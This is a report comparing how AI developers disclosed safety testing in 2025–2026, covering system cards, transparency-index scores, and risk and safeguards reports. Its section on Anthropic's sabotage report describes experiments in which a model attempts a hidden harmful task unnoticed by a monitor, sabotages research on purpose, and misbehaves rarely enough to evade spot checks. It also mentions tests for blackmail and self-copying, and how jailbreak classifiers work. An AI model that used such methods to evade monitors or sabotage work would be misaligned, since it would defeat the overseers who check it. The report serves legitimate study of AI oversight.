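Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 has 123 numbered pages. Pages 88 to 103 cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but almost entirely biological ones. Anthropic says it prioritizes biological risks and relies on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes for chemical ones. A US nuclear agency evaluates the models for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

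Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. A model needs level 3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Level 4 is for models that could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources. The card gives a description, a threshold and a result for most of its ten biological tests, so readers can see which results moved Anthropic towards level 3.

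The most realistic test was an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model improves people's performance. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4, and 63% with Opus 4. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the score without Claude. Every participant made at least one critical error.

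Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was under the 2.8 limit, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out level 3. Anthropic published the margins of error, so readers can see how uncertain the ratio is. The control group's average was 25% plus or minus 13 points. Opus 4's ratio would be about 1.7 if the true average were at the top of that range, and above 5 if it were at the bottom.

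Other tests gave more reason for caution. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 for three days saw substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 line at which Anthropic counts a result as evidence for level 3, and 0.72 on the other, in the zone that calls for more testing. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and far from the threshold of 27. Anthropic released Opus 4 under level 3 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed it, and released Sonnet 4 under level 2.

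Anthropic was also more candid than Google about ordinary misuse. Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 98.96% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported this as a slight decline and attributed it partly to the new model's greater skill in biology. Google reported changes relative to an older model, a format that could also have shown such a decline but not how often either model failed.

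Even this card has gaps. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results on weapons as too sensitive. It ran Opus 4 on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, the most realistic of its hacking tests, but reported only that the model generally did better than its predecessor. It wrote two short paragraphs saying that the UK and US government institutes had tested the model before release, but included none of their findings.

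The card also contained mistakes. Opus 4's speedup of a piece of code is about 74 times in the summary of the AI research tests, but 72.65 times in the detailed results a few pages later. In September Anthropic corrected some figures from one of its coding tests and noted the correction in a dated list of changes at the front of the card. It had already published the correct figures on 5 August, in the addendum for the next model.

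### What changed at each developer

Anthropic's cards grew the most. The Opus 4 card was its first to include a detailed alignment assessment, with 30 pages on questions such as whether the model would blackmail someone, try to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately underperform on tests. By the institute's account, no other developer had published a comparable assessment. In August, Anthropic also published a card for a minor upgrade, Opus 4.1. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* explained that Anthropic's policy didn't require new framework tests because the model wasn't "notably more capable" than Opus 4, but that the company had run automated ones anyway. OpenAI had used a similar argument to justify publishing no card for GPT-4.1.

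OpenAI's changes went both ways. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion, the category behind GPT-4o's medium rating, from its framework, according to Kahn and Nolan. The institute's entries for o3 and GPT-5 include no persuasion tests, although its categories might not have caught them. (xAI did run a persuasion test on Grok 4, and it was one that OpenAI had devised.)

OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's autonomy mainly with tasks the model always failed, but it used five separate evaluations of AI research skills on o3. The o3 card also has five pages on outside evaluators' work, compared with brief summaries for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, OpenAI added outside tests of biology and hacking.

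Google's April 2025 card contained no hacking results, a step back from its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5, which had included them. By May the card had results in four risk areas and a rating for each, under a framework that Google had first published only in May 2024.

xAI went from no published safety tests to a short card for Grok 4, with scores for biology, chemistry and hacking but no comparison with human performance. xAI also gave no rating under a safety framework, so the scores came without any indication of what would have been too high.

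The gap between the best- and worst-documented Western models widened in 2025, mostly because Anthropic and Meta moved in opposite directions. xAI's card is the main evidence that Western developers were not diverging in general. According to the institute, the Chinese developers continued to publish almost nothing on dangerous capabilities.

### Why page counts mislead

People often compare system cards by length, and Anthropic's are much longer than the others. The figures below come from the documents themselves for Claude and Gemini, and from the Future of Life Institute for the rest. The Institute also counted the pages on dangerous capabilities in every card except the first Gemini one.

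| Document | Total pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 123 | 36 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 May | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 |
| GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16 April | 7 | 0 |

Even the page counts are uncertain. Kahn and Nolan put the first Gemini card at six pages, but the file has seven numbered pages and a cover. Llama 4's card is a web page, and the institute got its count of 14.5 pages by printing it from a browser, so the count depends on the margins.

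DeepSeek's report on R1 is longer than Google's updated card but contains no safety evaluations. Technical reports are mostly about how a company built a model and how well it performs, so Google's report on Gemini 1.5, at more than 90 pages, gives little indication of how thorough its safety testing was in 2024. The Claude card's length also overstates how much of it concerns public safety, since 22 pages are about the welfare of the model itself.

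Merged cards also make length hard to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each covered two models in one document, and Google's May card covered two versions of one model. Anthropic repeated most tests for both Claude models, so a card for Opus 4 alone would be shorter but contain the same information about Opus 4.

Companies also keep running some tests that are no longer informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge, clearly beating human experts. A page about such a test adds little. Anthropic admitted as much about a virology test on which the previous Claude had already beaten the experts, and about a programming task that both new models passed.

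Counting only one document also leaves out anything the company published alongside it. Google's total excludes its 45-page paper on stealth, and Anthropic's excludes a 25-page report on its level 3 safeguards. Including both would bring Google closer to Anthropic in relative terms but not much closer in substance, since most of Google's paper is about how the tests work.

Even with those caveats, the growth in one developer's cards is striking. Willison's weblog post *System Card* put the Claude Opus 4 card at 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card released only three months earlier. The institute's November table cites page 148 of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card and page 43 of the GPT-5 card, so each has at least that many pages.

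The gap may have widened in 2026, but the evidence is weak. Participants in an online discussion in July 2026 gave the cards' lengths as 319 pages for Claude Fable 5, 77 for GPT-5.6 and 26 for Gemini 3, and said Gemini 3.5 had no comparable document. These counts are second-hand, and the Gemini 3 figure depends on which document someone counted, because Google had by then moved its framework results for Gemini 3 Pro into a separate report.

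## What scores and counts across many companies show

Five model cards can't show whether the industry as a whole published less. For that, people usually turn to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have used to score leading AI companies each year since 2023. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT.) The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

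The drop in the index is weaker evidence of a decline than it looks, because about two-thirds of the drop comes from changes in which companies the researchers scored, and most of the index has little to do with safety testing.

### How the index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into building the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its safety tests and safeguards; and 36 concern how people get and use it.

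The researchers scored each company's flagship model as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 came out too late to be included, so the 2025 scores mostly reflect the spring, when several companies' safety reports were late or missing.

Seven companies filled in a report covering all 100 indicators. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched the companies' websites, model cards, papers and regulatory submissions, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more, and this raised the average by almost 10 points.

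The researchers accept information from any official company source, so a fact that moved from a system card to a company web page still earns its point. The index is therefore closer to the replacement test than a comparison of system cards is. It doesn't fully meet that test, because the researchers ignore what outside evaluators publish and some indicators require disclosure at release.

The scoring process also prompts some of the disclosure it measures. In 2024, companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) calculated that this added 14.2 points to the average score, which would otherwise have been about 44.

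Something similar happened in 2025 with the security measures that keep people from stealing a model. A study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published nothing about these measures by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had published something about them, partly because the researchers asked.

### Taking the fall apart

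The researchers scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine in both years. The fall can be split into three steps.

| Companies in the average | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that the researchers scored again, in 2024 | 55.3 | -2.6 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 | -6.1 |
| The nine plus four newcomers in 2025 | 40.7 | -8.5 |

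The first step removes five companies or groups that averaged about 63 in 2024, among them Microsoft and that year's top scorer, a collaboration that included Hugging Face. The last step adds DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). These four had no earlier scores, so adding them lowered the average without any of them disclosing less than before.

The matched comparison, the middle step, shows a fall of 6.1 points, but this figure doesn't show the big differences between companies. The last two columns of the next table give Wan and colleagues' published percentages converted into points, for the indicators on risks and safeguards and for those on training data and computing power.

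| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Risks and safeguards, 2025 (of 10) | Data and computing, 2025 (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | 9 | 26 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | 4 | 18 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | -2 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | -5 | 7 | 3 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | -6 | 3 | 5 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | -9 | 6 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | -14 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | -29 | 1 | 7 |
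| Mistral | 55 | 18 | -37 | 1 | 0 |

(In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 fit their published average.)

Seven of the nine companies lost points. The other two, IBM and Writer, gained 47 between them, offsetting almost half of the others' losses. Neither competes with OpenAI or Google to build the most capable model. IBM estimated the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and Writer estimated $7–8 million for its own. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know where a model's training data came from before building a product on it.

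A better group for frontier models is the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Their average fell 11.2 points, from 49.6 to 38.4, nearly twice the drop for all nine companies. Meta accounts for more than half of the five-company drop, and the other four lost an average of 6.75 points.

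### Fewer reports and stricter questions

Even the matched figures compare two somewhat different exercises. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, the research center that hosts the project, 7 of the 23 companies it contacted (30%) agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 14 of 19 (74%) in 2024. One company said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. The drop is a small sign that companies cared less about being transparent, or at least about this index.

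Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging 54 points against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. One reason is that a company can reveal things nobody else could find, such as how it organizes its staff. Another is that the companies that didn't take part were probably less open anyway. On six indicators that the researchers could check from public material, such as whether a model has a change log, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. The gap is much narrower on these indicators than overall but doesn't disappear, so both explanations probably matter.

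Among the nine, only Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing their own reports. Anthropic still discussed its scores with the researchers and lost only five points. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because its flagship also changed, from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to Medium 3, which Mistral did not release for download.

The indicators changed even more than the participants did. Of the 100 indicators, only 9 are the same as in 2024, while 36 are reworked and 55 are new. In several cases the researchers deliberately made the requirements stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even one as general as "text generation". It now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

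Companies earned 89% of the available points for capabilities in 2024 and 40% in 2025, although 12 of the 13 still published test results in 2025. They lost points on harder questions, such as whether they had released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only two had done so, and none had adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions.

Some rules became easier to meet. A company that depends on a cloud provider for its energy figures can now earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. But judging by the capabilities scores, stricter rules could account for much of a six-point fall, and the published averages don't separate that effect from a real loss of information.

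Some losses are clearly real. Wan and colleagues describe several in which a company had answered a question in 2024 and no longer did in 2025:

- In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power. In 2025, it named nobody.
- For Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of behavior it wanted the model to avoid, such as helping with crime or giving unqualified medical advice. It published no such list for Llama 4.
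- In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI explained how it catches people who misuse its models and when it warns or suspends them. The o3 card says far less about enforcement.

The last two examples concern safety. The researchers would have accepted the information from any official source, so it probably wasn't just in a different document.

### The safety indicators alone

Ten indicators deal with safety, five on risks and five on safeguards. The Forum members earned 46% of these points in 2025, but only 15% of the points on training data and computing power. OpenAI is the most extreme case, with 7 of the 10 safety points but an overall score of 35. Its safety score matched Anthropic's and was higher than any other company's except IBM's. Among the nine companies' flagship models, excluding Mistral's, only Meta's had a lower overall score.

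The companies earned 26% of the points for disclosing computing power in 2025, down from 51% in 2024. Companies have commercial reasons to keep these figures private. Google told the researchers that the figures could help competitors work out its approach. The missing figures matter to people who study energy use or copyright, but they aren't relevant to whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

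Safety disclosure shows no comparable fall. Companies earned 31% of the points for safeguards in 2024 and 37% in 2025. In 2024, 5 of 14 companies had evaluated unintentional harms and 4 of 14 had evaluated deliberate misuse. In 2025, 4 of 13 evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Both the questions and the companies changed between the two years, so these comparisons are inexact, but they suggest that safety disclosure stayed about as poor as before.

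Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI met the 2025 standard. Google did not, which is consistent with its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google also earned no point for naming the outsiders it hired to evaluate risks, an omission that PauseAI UK complained about.

Meta is the clearest case of a decline that includes safety. It lost 13 points on the indicators about the model itself, compared with 8 on each of the other two groups. It ended with 1 of the 10 safety points and no points for safeguards. These scores are consistent with the thin Llama 4 card. Because the researchers looked beyond the card, the scores also make it less likely that Meta had published the details elsewhere.

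The yes-or-no format limits what the safety scores can show. Anthropic and OpenAI tie, although Anthropic's 30-page alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 had no equivalent at OpenAI. No indicator asks specifically about biological weapons or hacking, either. IBM earned all five points for risks, and the results in its report were scores for harms such as explicit content, violence and leaking personal information. These are useful to a business that wants a chatbot for its customers, but they say nothing about weapons. Almost all of IBM's answers also followed the format of the researchers' sample answers, so its 95 partly reflects how carefully it filled in the form. (The Stanford center has partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say did not affect the scoring.)

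The scores also miss improvements later in the year. xAI earned none of the ten safety points for Grok 3, but it published test results for Grok 4 in the summer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, concluded that xAI and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had shared more about how they assess risks than they had by the previous edition. Its reviewers still thought that companies paid too little attention to key risks and that the outside reviews were not truly independent.

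### Bias, privacy and the environment

The debate over frontier models focuses mostly on weapons and cyberattacks, but older model cards also covered harms such as bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines reporting on these harms. It draws on 186 reports that developers published with their models, going back to 2018, and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. It also draws on interviews with developers.

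They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report got 0 if it left the topic out and 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias. It got 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for results detailed enough to understand in context.

Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers' reporting had declined, especially on bias and environmental impact. Combining their published quarterly averages into yearly ones, with each model weighted equally, shows when the declines happened.

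| Topic | 2023 (38 models) | 2024 (74 models) | January–September 2025 (47 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as toxic or violent text | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Financial costs | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Environmental costs | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
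| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| All seven topics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Environmental reporting fell sharply in 2025. Reporting on bias had already dropped by 2024 and stayed at about that level in 2025. The 2025 average also doesn't show that the score across all topics rose from 0.28 in the second quarter, the lowest for any quarter since early 2022, to 0.66 in the third. That rise could easily be chance, since the third quarter included only 11 models.

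This isn't a matched comparison either, because a few prolific companies that report nothing can lower the result for a whole quarter. Scores for individual developers help with this problem. On bias, Meta scored 3 for Llama 2 in July 2023, but 1 for Llama 3 in April 2024 and 1 again for Llama 4. Google's bias score fell from 3 for Gemini 1.5 to 1 for Gemini 2.5, while its privacy score rose from 2 to 3. Meta's decline on bias therefore came before 2025, while Google's came between early 2024 and mid-2025.

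One developer said that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay", and that companies often run such evaluations only when the results help sell the product or affect business metrics, or when regulators require them. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Developers seem to have partly chosen to disclose less on these topics, since they had reported environmental costs in more detail before.

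Outside evaluations covered some of the same topics in more depth, averaging 2.62 out of 3 against 0.72 for developers' own reports. These averages exaggerate the gap, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for work on each topic, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. Still, outside researchers published substantial work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can study by asking a model questions and analyzing the answers.

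Unless a developer publishes its training costs, energy use and the pay of the people who label its data, outsiders can at best estimate them, because only the company or its suppliers have that information. Hardly anyone outside the companies evaluated how data labelers and moderators are treated, and only 12% of the developers' reports mentioned the subject.

For the topics outsiders can study, coverage depends on which models are popular. Researchers concentrated on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all released by April 2024, followed by Alibaba's Qwen models. A thorough study of bias in GPT-4 doesn't replace a missing result for a model released in 2025, which may behave differently. Reuel and colleagues therefore show that outsiders cover many of the topics that developers neglect, but not that a reader could find the missing result for a given model.

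They also left reports by organizations such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute out of their scores, because those reports mainly cover dangers such as biological weapons. Their findings therefore don't show whether outside evaluators made up for missing dangerous-capability tests.

### Counting Chinese releases

In October 2026, the technology research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Only 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to that specific model, and nine of those 31 had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

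The standard was fairly lenient, since any specific result for a named model counted, including one on toxicity, privacy or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). A general statement that the company had tested the model did not count. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, as an xAI adviser said the company had done for Grok 4.

Counting every release gives a lower percentage than counting only flagships would. The total averages about 95 models per company, which must include many small or specialized ones. The same method would also show gaps in the United States, where OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 and Google released around ten experimental Gemini models before 2.5 Pro. The American share would almost certainly be higher than 3.6%, but the size of the difference is unknown because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for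 American developers.

The published count isn't broken down by year, so it can't show whether Chinese developers disclosed more or less in 2025 than before. Other evidence suggests they disclosed little that year. In the transparency index, Alibaba earned none of the ten safety points for Qwen 3, and DeepSeek earned two for R1. SemiAnalysis reported that, even by September 2026, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

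Outside testing in China did little to make up for gaps in companies' own safety documentation in 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, runs a safety benchmark for Chinese models. Its first version, in April 2024, tested for traits such as a desire for power and hostility to humanity. The ChinAI newsletter issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* points out that the May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

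## Separate risk reports and evaluation web pages from developers

In 2025, developers published safety information outside their system cards in two main forms, risk reports and evaluations hubs. The risk reports contained much that cards had rarely covered, mostly about safeguards and the reasoning behind safety judgments. The hubs mostly repeated information from the cards, except in the case of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no card.

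### OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports

On 15 April 2025, the day after releasing GPT-4.1, OpenAI replaced its safety framework. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to writing two kinds of reports. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders that recommends whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's top leadership makes the final decision.

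| | Capabilities Report | Safeguards Report |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't cover | A model that reaches a threshold |
| What goes in | Results of automated tests, plus anything that affects how to interpret them | The ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any gaps in the information |
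| What OpenAI promises the public | The scope of testing, the evaluations in each risk category and the reasons for the release | Information about the safeguards, if the model is beyond the "High" threshold |

The thresholds apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI counts only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

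The two reports stay inside the company. OpenAI promises to publish "information about" its results, but allows itself to redact or summarize it to protect safety or its intellectual property. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI planned to release both reports with every new model, but the framework contains no such promise. The public gets a section of the system card. An unpublished report can't replace anything missing from a card, so neither report counts under the replacement test by itself.

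OpenAI's list of what it will publish leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If the leadership overruled the group and released a model, the list would not clearly require OpenAI to tell the public. OpenAI's employees, however, can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

The new framework also made the published ratings coarser. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. The GPT-4o card had listed the model as low on hacking and borderline medium on persuasion. Under the new system, a rating shows only whether a model is below High, and readers have to work out from the scores how far below.

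The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework committed OpenAI to little because it didn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves its advisory group to judge what is sufficient, so even a detailed public summary would give outsiders no fixed standard for checking the safeguards.

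In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for six earlier products. The six included GPT-4o and Deep Research, whose cards both came out weeks after release, but not GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 also shows how the label "frontier" can affect whether OpenAI's framework covers a release. OpenAI gives four examples of covered releases: every frontier model it releases to the public, agents that substantially advance what AI can do, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and small updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" excludes it from the first group, but it could still have belonged to the last. The advisory group decides ambiguous cases, and OpenAI published no such decision for GPT-4.1.

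### Anthropic's report on its level 3 safeguards

Anthropic's policy requires models that need level 3 protection to have safeguards against misuse and against theft of their weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anthropic described both sets of safeguards in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, which accompanied the launch of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

Anthropic published the report because it had switched the protections on as a precaution. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been well below the threshold but had improved somewhat on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic decided then to protect its next leading model regardless, partly to be ready early and partly to learn from using the safeguards. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might return to the older protections if not.

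The misuse safeguards concentrate on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defenses. Anthropic's outside experts said that making such a weapon takes a long time and often goes wrong, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. A method that works every time is therefore much more dangerous than a single leaked fact. Anthropic didn't aim to block easily available facts such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, although the safeguards often block them.

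The main defense is a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan what users type and what Claude writes, and block dangerous answers as they appear. Anthropic sorted possible uses of Claude into prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but close to dangerous, then trained the classifiers on artificial examples of each. At launch they covered only biological weapons, although the level 3 threshold also includes chemical, nuclear and radiological ones.

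Anthropic assumed that some attacks would get through. Slower, more accurate monitors look for them afterwards, outside researchers earn rewards for reporting them, and Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks. Vetted customers who do legitimate work in these fields can get exemptions.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights from theft. One, which Anthropic called preliminary, limits how much data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. The weights are a very large file, so copying them under this limit would take long enough for Anthropic to notice. Another control requires a second person to approve each employee's request to access the weights. The company did not aim to withstand state hackers who target it specifically, or sophisticated insiders. It had 5.2% of its staff working on security, near the bottom of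 the 5–10% that its policy had anticipated.

Anthropic withheld the details of the attacks it considered most likely, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them. It also gave few measurements in this report. It wrote that testers had found "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks and that the classifiers added a "moderate" amount of computing, but it gave no figure for how often the classifiers blocked harmless requests. It did not describe the "important suggestions" that outside auditors had made about its security plans. A table matches every requirement in Anthropic's policy to one or more measures, so readers can check that a measure exists but not how well it works. A companion report covers the misuse safeguards in more detail.

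Most of this was new to the public. The tests that led to the decision are in the system card, and Anthropic briefly repeated the conclusion in the safeguards report. The material on weight theft, published on launch day, covers a subject on which most companies that made the White House commitments had published nothing by the end of 2024.

### The pilot sabotage report

Anthropic (2025) followed in the autumn with a different kind of document, the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It does not cover misuse by people.

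Anthropic's policy did not require the report. The policy would have required this sort of argument if Opus 4 had crossed a higher threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for models that would cross that threshold.

A system card usually goes from tests to a rating. Here Anthropic started from its conclusion, that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", and set out what would have to be true for that to hold. It made three main claims about Opus 4:

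- It is unreliable on very complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next, although it may do something clearly harmful in rare, isolated cases.

For each claim, Anthropic asked whether Opus 4 could have produced the evidence by deceiving its testers, and judged this very unlikely. On the first claim, it argued that the model would have had difficulty pretending to be unreliable because Anthropic had trained it hard to be more reliable. Pretending would also have been a poor strategy, because Anthropic gives an unreliable model less work and access.

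The evidence for the second claim came partly from three experiments. In the first, Opus 4 had to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without a monitor noticing. When it could reason at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. In the second, it had to do machine-learning research badly on purpose. It either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor could catch it often enough, or did the work adequately. The third tested whether the model could misbehave rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. It did extremely poorly in the conditions closest to real use.

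Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in these results because better prompting might have brought out noticeably more skill. It also disclosed that it had applied some pressure during training that probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic said it had moved away from this practice in newer models.

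The report then covers nine ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of future models, or distorting decisions inside a government. For each, Anthropic explained how much reassurance it took from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the chance of catching the sabotage, and anything specific to that route. Anthropic was least able to rule out a model leaking its developer's secrets, but it also considered this route the furthest from direct catastrophe. It declined to put a probability on the overall risk.

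Anthropic blacked out passages that could help people misuse the model or that were commercially sensitive. An internal team and the outside evaluator METR read the full text, commented on whether the redactions were appropriate, and wrote reviews that Anthropic published with the report. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished documentation on how it had ruled out a higher risk level.

The report has mixed results on the replacement test. The system card already contained much of the evidence for the first claim and a preview of the secret-task experiment. The report added the argument about the nine routes and fuller descriptions of how Anthropic monitors its models.

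Anthropic did not finalize the report until 26 October, 157 days after it released Opus 4 to the public, and it mostly limited the evidence to what it knew by 20 August. By then it had also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic decided that the report's argument also covered Opus 4.1 but not these two, so readers had no such argument for its newest models. During the review, it had noticed that the newer models sometimes recognized when they were being tested, which it called a warning sign for the kinds of tests the report relied on.

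In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and began requiring risk reports every three to six months. A fixed schedule prevents a company from quietly dropping the reports, but it doesn't guarantee that one will be ready the day a new model comes out.

### Separate reports for gpt-oss and Gemini 3 Pro

OpenAI and Google each published a separate document about dangerous capabilities in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's accompanied gpt-oss, two models whose weights the company released publicly in August. People who have a model's weights can train it further and remove its safeguards, so testing only the released version would not show how dangerous it could become. OpenAI's framework therefore recommends that testers fine-tune a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights.

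In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking competitions and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to biological threats. The modified model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both areas. gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in biology than other downloadable models.

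Meta had not given this kind of evidence for Llama 4. The evidence is limited because, as OpenAI's own framework points out, a one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities gives only a lower bound on them. That matters more for a downloadable model, which the company can't withdraw. The study and the gpt-oss card came out with the model. The card included the main conclusions, so the study mostly added the method and the detailed comparisons.

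Google provides the clearest example of information moving to a separate report. Around half of the longer Gemini 2.5 Pro card was about dangerous capabilities. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google put the detailed results of the tests under its safety framework into a *Frontier Safety Framework Report*, published within days of the November launch. The report covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment and harmful manipulation, the last of which Google had not rated in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of its critical capability levels. Comparing only the two cards would give the false impression that Google had stopped publishing most of its results.

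### OpenAI's evaluations hub

OpenAI launched its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) on 14 May 2025. A system card describes a model at launch, while OpenAI planned to update the hub periodically and let readers compare several models on the same tests. There were four groups of tests, all in text:

- Disallowed content: whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as requests for hateful material or illegal advice, and still answers harmless ones.
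- Jailbreaks: whether it stays safe when a user tries to trick it. OpenAI used StrongReject, a public collection of known tricks, and prompts that human testers had written.
- Hallucinations: how often it gets facts wrong without access to the web, on 4,000 short questions and on a set of questions about people.
- Instruction hierarchy: whether it follows the right instruction when two conflict. OpenAI's own rules should win over those of a developer who builds on the model, and the developer's should win over the user's.

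eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025) reported the range of scores across the models shown that month. A perfect score is 1, except for hallucination rates, where lower is better.

| Test | Range across models |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | About 0.99 for most models |
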